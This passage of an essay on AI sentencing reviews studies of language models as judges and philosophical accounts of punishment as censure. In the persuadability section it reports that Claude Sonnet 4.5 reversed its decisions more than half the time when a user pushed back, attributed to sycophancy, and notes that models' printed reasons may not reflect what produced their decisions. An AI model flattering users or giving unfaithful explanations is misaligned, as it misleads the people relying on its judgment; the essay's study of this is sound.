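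Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by telling it to consider sympathy and by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that neither instruction worked. Even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The failed prediction matters for mercy because a program could forecast that sympathy would sway judges without being swayed by it, but GPT-4o failed to do so.

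Posner's explanation in the lecture is that models learn from the "official story" of the law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges. If a judge is lenient out of pity but writes that the evidence was weak, a model trained on her opinion will associate the leniency with weak evidence rather than pity.

### A car accident under two kinds of law

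In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a more ordinary case. The case came from an experiment in which Klerman and Spamann asked 61 federal judges which state's law applied to an invented car accident. According to a French article, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, the versions varied the state where the court sat, the place of the accident, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

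A court in Wyoming had to follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota had to follow a standard, which is looser than a rule, and apply the law of the state with the significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, an article in a Czech technology magazine, lists the results for the judges and the other models:

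| Who decided | Legally correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Not all language models, therefore, follow rules strictly. A score near 50 per cent is also hard to interpret, because it could come from guessing or from always choosing the law of the place where the accident happened. If the parties never lived there and the cases were split evenly between the two states, a model that always chose that law would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case.

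### Error or equity

The judges may have made mistakes, in which case GPT-5 was the better judge. Deciding which state's law governs an accident is technical, and judges who seldom do it could easily get it wrong. Some of them made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago report.

Posner and Saran suggest another reading, in which judges who depart from the expected answer may be deliberately using the discretion a standard gives them to avoid a result that seems wrong. Such a departure would be equity. According to Computertrends, Posner and Saran call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad decision.

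In the accident case, the evidence suggests that the judges' departures from the law were errors rather than attempts to correct unjust results. Such attempts would be expected to help the more sympathetic party, but the judges did not favour that party any more than GPT-5 did. They followed the law somewhat more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, as the second reading predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1's score of 50 per cent also looks more like error than wisdom.

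The war-crimes appeal fits the second reading better, since sympathy did affect the judges there. But they were deciding whether to uphold a lower court's decision. Pity for a defendant is a reason to punish him less, and it is much harder to see why it should change their view of whether the lower court got the law right. Their response counts as equity only if they were responding to something that made the law unjust in his case, and it was bias if they merely liked him better.

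An experiment could separate equity from likeability by varying what makes Mara sympathetic. In one version, she breaks into Tom's flat to get warm on a freezing night. In the other, she breaks in to steal, but she is charming and well spoken. A judge with a sense of equity would give a shorter sentence only in the first version, and a judge swayed by likeability would do so only in the second. A strict rule-follower would give the statutory six months in both. Scoring the answers only by whether they match the statute would count the equitable sentence as an error.

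Posner and Saran leave open whether following the law more accurately made GPT-4o a better judge or a worse one. They point out that the students decided as GPT-4o did, and that most people would not consider those students qualified to be judges. That is a weak argument against the model, because students lack many things that judges have, and a willingness to set precedent aside for a sympathetic defendant may not be the one whose absence makes them unqualified.

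### The average judge as a benchmark

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers tried prompts with the case alone, with examples added, and with an instruction to reason step by step. Because there is no legally correct sentence length, they measured accuracy by closeness to the judges' average. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to that average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

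A program that ignored the case file and always printed the average sentence would get a perfect score on this test, but the score doesn't measure whether a sentence is deserved. In the earlier example of uniform sentencing, the five burglary sentences were 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months, though each burglar deserved six. The program would give all five the average of 12 months, twice what they deserve.

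| Who sentences | Average distance from 12 months | Average distance from the deserved six |
|---|---|---|
| The five judges | 3.6 | 6 |
| A program that always gives 12 | 0 | 6 |
| A program that always gives 10 | 2 | 4 |
| A program that always gives 14 | 2 | 8 |
| A program that always gives 6 | 6 | 0 |

The program that gives every burglar the sentence he deserves scores worst. The programs that give 10 and 14 months score the same, although one is closer to the deserved sentence than the judges are and the other is further from it.

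The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that models which beat the judges on this measure are closer to any plausible one. This is true of a model that always gives the judges' exact average, if error is measured by squared distance. The five judges' average squared distance from six months was 54. Always giving their average of 12 months would reduce it to 36, and the improvement would be the same whatever the correct sentence was. But the argument fails for a model that is only near the average. The program that always gives 14 months is nearer the average than the judges typically are, yet its squared distance from six months is 64, which is worse than the judges' 54.

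This benchmark penalizes mercy most. Suppose nine judges give Mara six months and a tenth, out of compassion, gives her three. The average is 5.7 months, so the nine are off by 0.3 and the merciful judge by 2.7. Her mercy earns her the worst score of the ten, and a program tuned to the benchmark would learn never to show mercy as she did.

The lower disparity is also weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the spread among 123 judges reflects the views of 123 different people, whereas a model that answers the same question repeatedly is more like one judge sentencing the same offender many times. A second Haifa study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), offers better evidence because it found agreement between different models as well as between runs of the same one. But models trained on much of the same text may agree because they learnt the same assumptions from it.

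In that pilot study, which used real cases, the models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were about as severe. Hu and colleagues got worse results from smaller models, whose sentences were off by 65 months on average. But a correlation across many crimes is a poor measure of leniency. Suppose a court hears 25 cases each of four crimes, for which it normally gives 1, 6, 24 and 60 months. In five of the burglaries, which normally get six months, it shows mercy and gives three. A program that always gives the normal sentence would miss all five acts of mercy, but its correlation with the court would still be above 0.999.

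### Swayed by the better advocate

In a real case, Mara's lawyer would argue for leniency and a prosecutor against it. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how far the quality of the arguments decides the outcome. They took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty set-ups, using these and other models, then acted as judge and made about 24,000 decisions in all. In each decision, the judge saw the facts and one argument per side.

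Since each advocate argued for both sides at random, its identity should make no difference to a judge that looks only at the merits. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure persuadability as

persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is 50/200 = 0.25, the amount by which its win rate exceeds one half. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won over 90 per cent of the time with the most persuadable judge.

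Some persuadability is desirable, because a judge that no argument could move would not be considering what the parties said. But a low persuadability figure can mean either that the judge has a view of its own or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In another test, they gave each model only an argument against its own first answer, sometimes after reminding it of that answer.

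| Model acting as judge | Stronger advocate wins, most uneven pairing | Decision changes when the order is reversed | Decision changes after an opposing argument | The same, with a reminder of its first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
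| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano is close to guessing, although it looks like the most independent judge in the first column. Reversing the order changed 58 per cent of its decisions, and choosing at random would have changed half. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom gave way to an opposing argument presented on its own, but did so more than half the time when the argument came as a user's reply to its answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models acquire when developers train them to be helpful.

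Advocacy changed these models' decisions, while a sympathetic defendant did not change GPT-4o's. The two findings are compatible if models respond to considerations presented as law. Submissions based mainly on the text of the law did better than those based mainly on its purpose, though Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them. A lawyer who wanted leniency for Mara might therefore do better to argue that her exhaustion reduced her culpability than to appeal to the model for sympathy. The court would then record what may have been a plea for mercy as an argument about what she deserved.

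The lawyer Mara could afford would also matter. If she has an overworked lawyer and Ines has an excellent one, the same plea could fail for Mara and succeed for Ines. Human judges respond to good lawyers too, and the experiment had no human judges for comparison. Two law graduates compared pairs of the arguments, but they agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. The models consistently ranked GPT-4o's arguments last, and neither graduate did. The models were apparently responding to something that the graduates did not consider important.

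The appeals depended on disputed points of law, so the results may not apply to sentencing. But they fit with other evidence that models are unreliable on such points. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal text were unstable and differed from people's.

### Emotion on instruction

If a model does not respond to sympathy, a programmer might instruct it to be sympathetic. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such instructions, using fear, anger and other emotions. They compared prompts that described an emotion for the model to adopt with a method that altered the model's internal activity directly, by adding a pattern of numbers associated with the emotion.

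Many of the tests offered a choice between a gamble and a guaranteed sum. With no emotion in the prompt, Qwen3, a small reasoning model, nearly always chose whichever was worth more on average. It almost never gambled when the prompt described fear, however good the odds, and it gambled more when the prompt described anger, even if the guaranteed sum was worth more. Fear and anger push people in the same directions, but far less strongly. Altering the models' internal activity had smaller, more human-looking effects, but less reliably. Reasoning before answering made the models more rational, but also more sensitive to induced emotion.

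These results concern choices about money and don't show how a model would sentence defendants, but they suggest a risk in prompting a model to be merciful. The model prompted to act frightened gave less weight to the odds. One prompted to act compassionate might similarly give less weight to the facts and sentence every defendant to three months, whereas a merciful judge's compassion depends on the person in front of her. By contrast, telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy changed nothing.

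Tak and colleagues illustrate the first method with a model that calculates that a gamble is worth taking but declines it because the user wants the model to show fear. Similarly, a model could shorten Mara's sentence because it was told to be compassionate, rather than because of anything about her.

Even without induced emotion, small models can contradict themselves on moral questions. *Incoherent by Design* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested three of them, Mistral 7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B, by asking each to reason within one ethical theory at a time. One conflict it studied, between emotional motivation and cold reasoning, is close to the conflict between mercy and rules. Each model answered three differently framed questions about each scenario, and the researchers translated the answers into formal logic to look for contradictions. In the worst results, 78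 per cent of the pairs of answers contradicted each other.

This rate calls for some caution because three answers make only three pairs, so a few contradictions can produce a high percentage. The questions also sometimes differed slightly in the moral conflict as well as the wording, and a person might reasonably answer those differently. The models are far less capable than GPT-5, so the result is a poor guide to the models a court would probably use.

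### Responsible, but no worse off

Retributive justice requires a step from judging someone responsible to treating her worse for it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested a similar step in medicine. Two patients need the same kidney, one with a blameless history and the other with health she has damaged herself, for example by drinking heavily. The study asked 12 models how responsible the second patient was and who should get the kidney, then compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study. Seven of the models were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

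The models and people rated the patient's responsibility for her behaviour almost the same, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. But most people gave the kidney to the patient with the blameless history, while the models generally chose at random and called it unfair to decide by past behaviour. Reasoning raised the responsibility ratings for most model families, and if anything it made the random choice more common.

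A retributivist could agree with every one of the models' answers, so the answers don't show that the models cannot connect desert with its consequences. Being responsible for an act is only one of the conditions for deserving to suffer for it. Heavy drinking may wrong nobody else, and even if it did, a hospital has no authority to punish it by withholding a kidney. The models also lowered their ratings sharply, and more than people did, when the patient had no access to information about the risk. Retributivists likewise think ignorance can reduce culpability.

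A closer test would use a crime, asking a model how responsible Mara and Nico were for the burglary and then asking it to sentence them. If it rated her at 1 and him at 0.4 but gave both six months, the first judgment would have had no effect on the second. This test is worth running because the kidney study shows that agreement about responsibility does not guarantee agreement about what should follow.

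### A pattern of leniency and a reason for it

Suppose a model gives Mara three months and explains that her brother needs her. Her brother's need might have had no effect on the sentence the model chose. Posner said in his lecture that models give plausible legal reasons, but that it is unclear whether these reasons motivate their decisions.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that better technology cannot turn an AI system's predictions into valid judicial decisions. Even if a system accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations between things such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. A valid decision has to rest on the kind of rationale we expect from a judge, and these correlations don't provide one.

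One objection is that describing a model's mechanism does not settle whether it has reasons for its decisions. A judge's decisions come from neural activity, which is not a rationale either, but we still credit her with reasons because her decisions change when the reasons do. Experimenters can test whether a model's decisions change in the same way.

They could start by removing the brother from Mara's file. If the model still gives three months, he was not the reason. They could then put him back and reverse the order of the lawyers' arguments. If the sentence rises to six months, the order was part of the cause. The evidence from the appeals suggests that even the most consistent models would sometimes fail this check.

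A model could pass both checks simply by giving every carer three months. So the experimenters would also have to change how much the brother benefits from Mara's care. In one version, Mara neglects him. In another, he would be happier with his aunt, who has offered to take him in. A merciful judge might well decide differently in these versions, although the file still calls Mara his only carer. A model that had only learnt to give carers three months would do so each time.

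The newest models that Posner and Saran or Suttle and Lillis tested were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their results therefore do not cover GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which the experiment on apologies used, or any model released since. Newer models may not behave like older ones, since scores on the accident case ranged from 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 100 per cent for GPT-5.

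If a newer model responded correctly to every change in Mara's story, it would be tracking the reasons for leniency better than many people do. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could still deny that it acted on those reasons, and testing more cases would not settle the disagreement, because both sides could accept all the results.

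## What depends on who is judging

Suppose a program gave every offender the sentence that a wise judge would give, whatever the facts of the case. It gives Mara six months, which is what she deserves, so nobody could object to the length of her sentence. But many philosophers think that punishing people also means condemning them, and it is doubtful that a program can condemn anyone.

### Punishment as condemnation

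The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that a punishment expresses condemnation, while a penalty such as a parking ticket does not. If Mara had to spend six months in quarantine because of an infection, she would lose as much freedom as in prison, but nobody would be condemning her. Censure is the condemnation in a punishment, as distinct from the hardship.

*Punishment as Language* quotes Feinberg's definition of punishment as a conventional device for expressing resentment, indignation and disapproval. These attitudes may belong to the official who punishes or to the people "in whose name" he does it. Guenther, in *Criminal Law Crime and Punishment*, describes the condemnation as addressed both to the offender, as someone responsible for what she did, and to the victim, as someone she wronged. So Tom has an interest in the condemnation too, even if he never wanted Mara in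 prison.

An obvious objection is that words would be enough, since a court could convict Mara, denounce the burglary and send her home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. Von Hirsch thinks the hardship is mainly meant to give people who are unmoved by moral criticism an extra, prudential reason to obey the law. Duff thinks the hardship is part of the message. He compares punishment to a penance, a burden that keeps Mara's attention on what she did and lets her make amends for it. Critics answer that amends are worth little unless they are voluntary, and that a liberal state should not try to improve its citizens' characters.

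For Duff, punishment is also one side of a dialogue. In a trial, Mara's fellow citizens call her to answer for breaking a law that is hers as well as theirs. In punishing her, they should try to persuade her that the burglary was wrong but leave her free to remain unpersuaded. Duff objects that systems that aim only to prevent crime treat offenders as dangerous outsiders.

In *Freedom and Resentment*, first published in 1962, Strawson (2003) treats blame as part of ordinary relations between people. We resent those who show us ill will and are grateful to those who show us good will. But we take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards someone who is severely deranged, and think about how to manage or treat him. On this account, blaming Mara is a way of treating her as a person. If Tom learnt that she had broken in during a psychotic episode, he might stop resenting her and start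 wondering what help she needed. Strawson thought that people could not give up resentment and gratitude altogether, and that no discovery about the causes of behaviour would make it rational to try.

### Whether a machine can censure

The case against the machine combines these three views:

1. To censure Mara is to hold her answerable for a wrong, and the severity of her sentence expresses how serious the wrong was.
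2. Only those to whom she is answerable can do this.
3. She is answerable to Tom and to her fellow citizens, who live under the same law.
4. A program is not one of them, and she owes it nothing.
5. So a program cannot censure her, even if its sentence is exactly right.

This argument applies however clever the program is. Suppose Tom's cousin, a retired judge from another country, hears the story over dinner and says that Mara deserves six months. She is right, and she may sincerely disapprove of Mara, but her opinion is not a sentence. A future machine that could feel indignation would be in the same position unless people had come to accept it as a member of their community.

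The best reply is that all five steps are right but don't matter, because the sentence is the state's and not the program's. Feinberg's definition already allows for this, since it includes those in whose name the official acts. A legislature that fixes a mandatory sentence for murder doesn't know who will serve it, and the judge who imposes it may be bored or think it too long. Few people would conclude that the murderer has not been censured. If a judge can look up Mara's sentence in a printed table and still condemn her, it seems odd that the judge couldn't condemn her after looking it up in a program.

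This reply works well for the fact that Mara is condemned, but less well for how severely she is condemned. Six months expresses a more serious condemnation than three. When the figure comes from a statute or from rules that people wrote by hand, somebody decided that such burglaries were that serious and can defend the decision in public. Nobody may ever have decided this if a program learnt its figures from thousands of old cases.

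Just as Mara can apologise in words she did not write, a court can probably condemn her using a figure that a program calculated, as long as someone who speaks for the public has considered the figure and would stand by it.

Some critics of blame would welcome a court that felt no resentment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that anger leads courts to condemn the whole person instead of the act, and that it has contributed to overly long sentences. They would hold Mara responsible without blaming her. Retributivists reply that well-directed anger shows how seriously people take a wrong, which is a form of respect for Tom. Even if the critics are right, their court would have to treat Mara as someone who can answer for herself.

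### A judge who reads out the figure

Imagine the judge in Mara's case has not opened the file. She looks at the screen, says "six months" and calls the next case.

By Feinberg's definition, the judge has punished Mara. She holds the office, the public understands what a prison sentence means, and the state backs it. The defence that the state speaks through the sentence meets this definition, but perhaps too easily, because it would also do so if the program had printed "six years" by mistake and the judge had read that out.

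Duff's account gives a different result. When Mara asks why she got six months and not three, the judge can only say that the program chose it. If she then says that she had hardly slept for a month because of her brother, this could not change anything for anyone in the room. The court has announced a sentence to her without entering into a dialogue. In Strawson's terms, it has handled her as a case to process, although the law she broke still applies to her as a responsible person.

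Now suppose the judge reads the file, hears Mara, asks why the program gave the confession so little weight, and still decides that six months is right. Mara serves the same sentence, but this time a person has judged her. The judge did not do the arithmetic, but Feinberg's, Duff's and Strawson's views do not require her to.

The sentencing transcript might not show whether Mara's judge considered the figure or merely adopted it. A court could find out by planting mistakes in practice files, such as a conviction that belongs to another defendant with the same surname. A judge who considers the figure should catch many of these mistakes, while one who merely adopts it will catch none.

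### The right to be heard and to receive reasons

A defendant's right to speak before sentencing is partly a way of getting the facts right. Mara's file may show that she lives with a brother but not that she is the only adult who looks after him. A program would need this fact to give the wise sentence, so somebody would have to ask her.

But suppose the program could predict everything Mara would say and had already taken it into account, so that a hearing would add no information. Someone who values hearings only for their accuracy should then abolish them. On Duff's view, Mara would still have a complaint, because being called to answer is different from having someone predict your answer. Most people who have waited for a chance to explain themselves will understand this, though it is hard to say how many months of accuracy would be worth giving up for a hearing.

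Reasons also let Mara's lawyer find a mistake and appeal, and they let the public see what the court is doing. They commit the judge who gives them, since later defendants can hold her to what she said. A program can print an equally good explanation, but the earlier tests of language models suggest that it may not describe what produced the figure. Reasons are most reliable when they come from a program whose rules people wrote and published, because the rules the court cites are then the ones that determined the sentence.

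Thomsen proposes a demanding standard of transparency, under which a program is transparent to someone who can reliably predict its output for any input. That person needs access to the program's rules, which Eric Loomis did not have, and the rules must be simple enough to follow. Thomsen adds that human judges are far from transparent and often give inaccurate reasons for their decisions. This criticism is fair, but a judge still commits herself in a way that a program does not. Even if her reason is false, she has publicly vouched for it, and an appeal court can overturn a sentence that it does not support.

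### Thomsen's defence of automated sentencing

Thomsen argues that a well-designed program would come closer to the just sentence than judges do, and that we have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest. He concludes that courts should use the program if all else is equal, and then examines whether it is.

People often object that every case is unique and that only a human being can weigh so many details. Thomsen replies that a judge can enter the details that take judgment, such as whether there were mitigating circumstances, and that people are bad at weighing them. On privacy, he argues that a program with hand-written rules needs no more information about Mara than a judge does. Some say that ethics has no right answers, but he replies that there would then be no moral ground for objecting to the program either.

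Disagreement about the right theory is a more serious problem. Thomsen suggests weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true. In his example, three theories have probabilities of 45, 30 and 25 per cent and recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The weighted average is

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101 days

He notes that a proper version would have to allow for theories on which too much punishment is much worse than too little. The idea has some appeal, since a judge who is only 55 per cent sure of her favourite theory should hesitate to do something that is horrendous according to its main rival. But 101 days is not the right sentence under any of the three theories. A judge who imposed it could describe it to the defendant as a sensible compromise under uncertainty, but not as what he deserved, so it would be difficult to read the figure as a measure of how wrong his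 act was.

Thomsen takes a political objection most seriously. In many countries, politicians have won votes by promising harsher punishment, and judges have used their discretion to soften the results. A government that commissioned a sentencing program would probably make it at least as harsh as the present law, with no judge left to soften its sentences. He concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in theory but that perhaps we should not try it.

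The objections he reviews do not include censure. If censure by a person has value, all else is not equal, and he must also show that a fairer sentence outweighs the loss of that censure. He probably can in many cases. If the judge would give Mara twelve months and the program six, it is hard to believe that being condemned by a person is worth six undeserved months to her or to anyone else. The argument is weaker when the two sentences differ by a week, or when a judge could consult the program and then decide for herself.

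### Human superiority and legitimacy

Bracanović (2025), in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, suspects that much of the resistance to these algorithms comes from a belief in human superiority, and argues that this belief may be unfounded. The argument draws on Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher who holds that like interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. In Bracanović's example, a prisoner called Mr Blue loses his chance of parole because an algorithm rates him as high-risk. He complains that it compared him with other people instead of judging him as an individual. Bracanović answers that Mr Blue's interest in an individual assessment counts, but so do the interests of the people he might harm, and that judges have biases too.

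Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?* mentions that a human judge may become harsher when hungry, though Bracanović acknowledges that critics have questioned the methods of the research on hungry judges.

The argument also relies on the overly optimistic assumption that algorithms will predict at least as well as judges, so that at worst courts will only save time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research in which the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American tool, had a higher false positive rate than judges deciding alone.

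Bracanović says that guilt has to be established individually, whereas the risk of a new offence is a matter of probability, for which statistics about other people are appropriate. In 2009, for example, DNA from a glove at the scene of a Berlin jewellery robbery matched a pair of identical twins. At least one of them was almost certainly involved, but both went free because nobody could tell which. What Mara deserves, like her guilt, depends on what she did, so by the same distinction her deserved sentence calls for an individual judgment. Bracanović's case for tools that inform judges about parole therefore gives little support to a machine that decides how severely to condemn someone.

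Chiao, who proposed the program that predicts judges' sentences, wants to compare computers with the courts we have rather than with an ideal that no court achieves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, van Wingerden and Plesničar agree that a small improvement is worth having, but object that nobody can recognise one without knowing what the ideal is. They propose legitimacy as the test and ask whether a human or a machine is better able to reach a legitimate sentence.

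A criminal sentence is legitimate in the normative sense if the court had the right to impose it and decided it in the right way. It is legitimate in the empirical sense if people accept it as legitimate. A sentence can be legitimate in one sense and not the other. For example, a town could accept the sentences of a judge who secretly took bribes and reject those of an honest judge because of her accent. A survey can therefore measure empirical legitimacy, but establishing normative legitimacy takes an argument.

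### Experiments on how fair a machine seems

People generally think a human judge is fairer than an algorithm. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia studied this gap in two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. According to Innovation Origins, a technology news site, human judges scored an average of 4.4 out of 7 for procedural fairness and AI judges slightly below 4. An AI judge that held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand seemed as fair to participants as a human judge who did neither.

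In *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) found something similar for decisions by public authorities. Reasons sufficiently tailored to the individual raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, which closed most of the gap between them.

Another way to close the gap is to add a person. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, which describes an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

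Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that people rated decisions by AI judges as less fair than decisions by human judges. Participants rated decisions by a human with an AI about the same as a human's, even when the human barely reviewed the case. Adding the human closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

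These results would reassure a court that wanted to introduce a sentencing program, but they should worry everyone else, because the judge who read out Mara's sentence without opening the file would have seemed about as fair as one who had studied it. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing", meaning that nominal human supervision can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Suppose one court uses an accurate program with no judge, and another uses a program that doubles every burglar's sentence, with a judge who glances at each result. The experiments suggest that people who did not know about the doubling would think the second court was fairer.

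Public acceptance still matters, because people who distrust the courts may be less willing to obey them. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, cite research in which harsher sanctions deterred further misconduct only when people felt they had been treated neutrally or fairly. They also tested whether people expect a sentence to deter others more if an AI program chose it. They gave each of 209 people one of two stories. In one, somebody who refused to pick up a dog's waste had to do two hours of community service. In the other, somebody who set fire to dry grass and destroyed ten hectares of forest went to prison for a year. Either a judge or an AI program had decided the sentence.

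On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the deterrent effect at 4.46 on average for the AI and 4.14 for the judge. The difference was statistically significant for the dog waste but not for the fire. The experiment did not test why the two cases differed. People may see a clean-up order as similar to a parking ticket, where they care mainly about whether the penalty is predictable, but expect a court to condemn an arsonist. The experiment was also too small to support firm conclusions, and the participants were mostly friends, relatives and fellow students of the students who recruited them. They were guessing how other people would behave, so the ratings do not show whether AI sentences deter anyone.

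### The European rule

An amendment has postponed the duties that the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act places on high-risk systems, including those that assist judges. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in courts and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

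One of these duties is human oversight, which must mean more than a person having the final say, since even the judge who never opened Mara's file had that. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, concludes that overseeing such systems is too big a task for the judges who use them to handle alone. This seems right even for conscientious judges. Mara's judge can check whether the file gives the correct value for the watch and can ask Mara about her brother, but cannot tell from one case whether the program is harsher on burglars from the east side of town, which would take thousands of cases and somebody whose job is to compare them.
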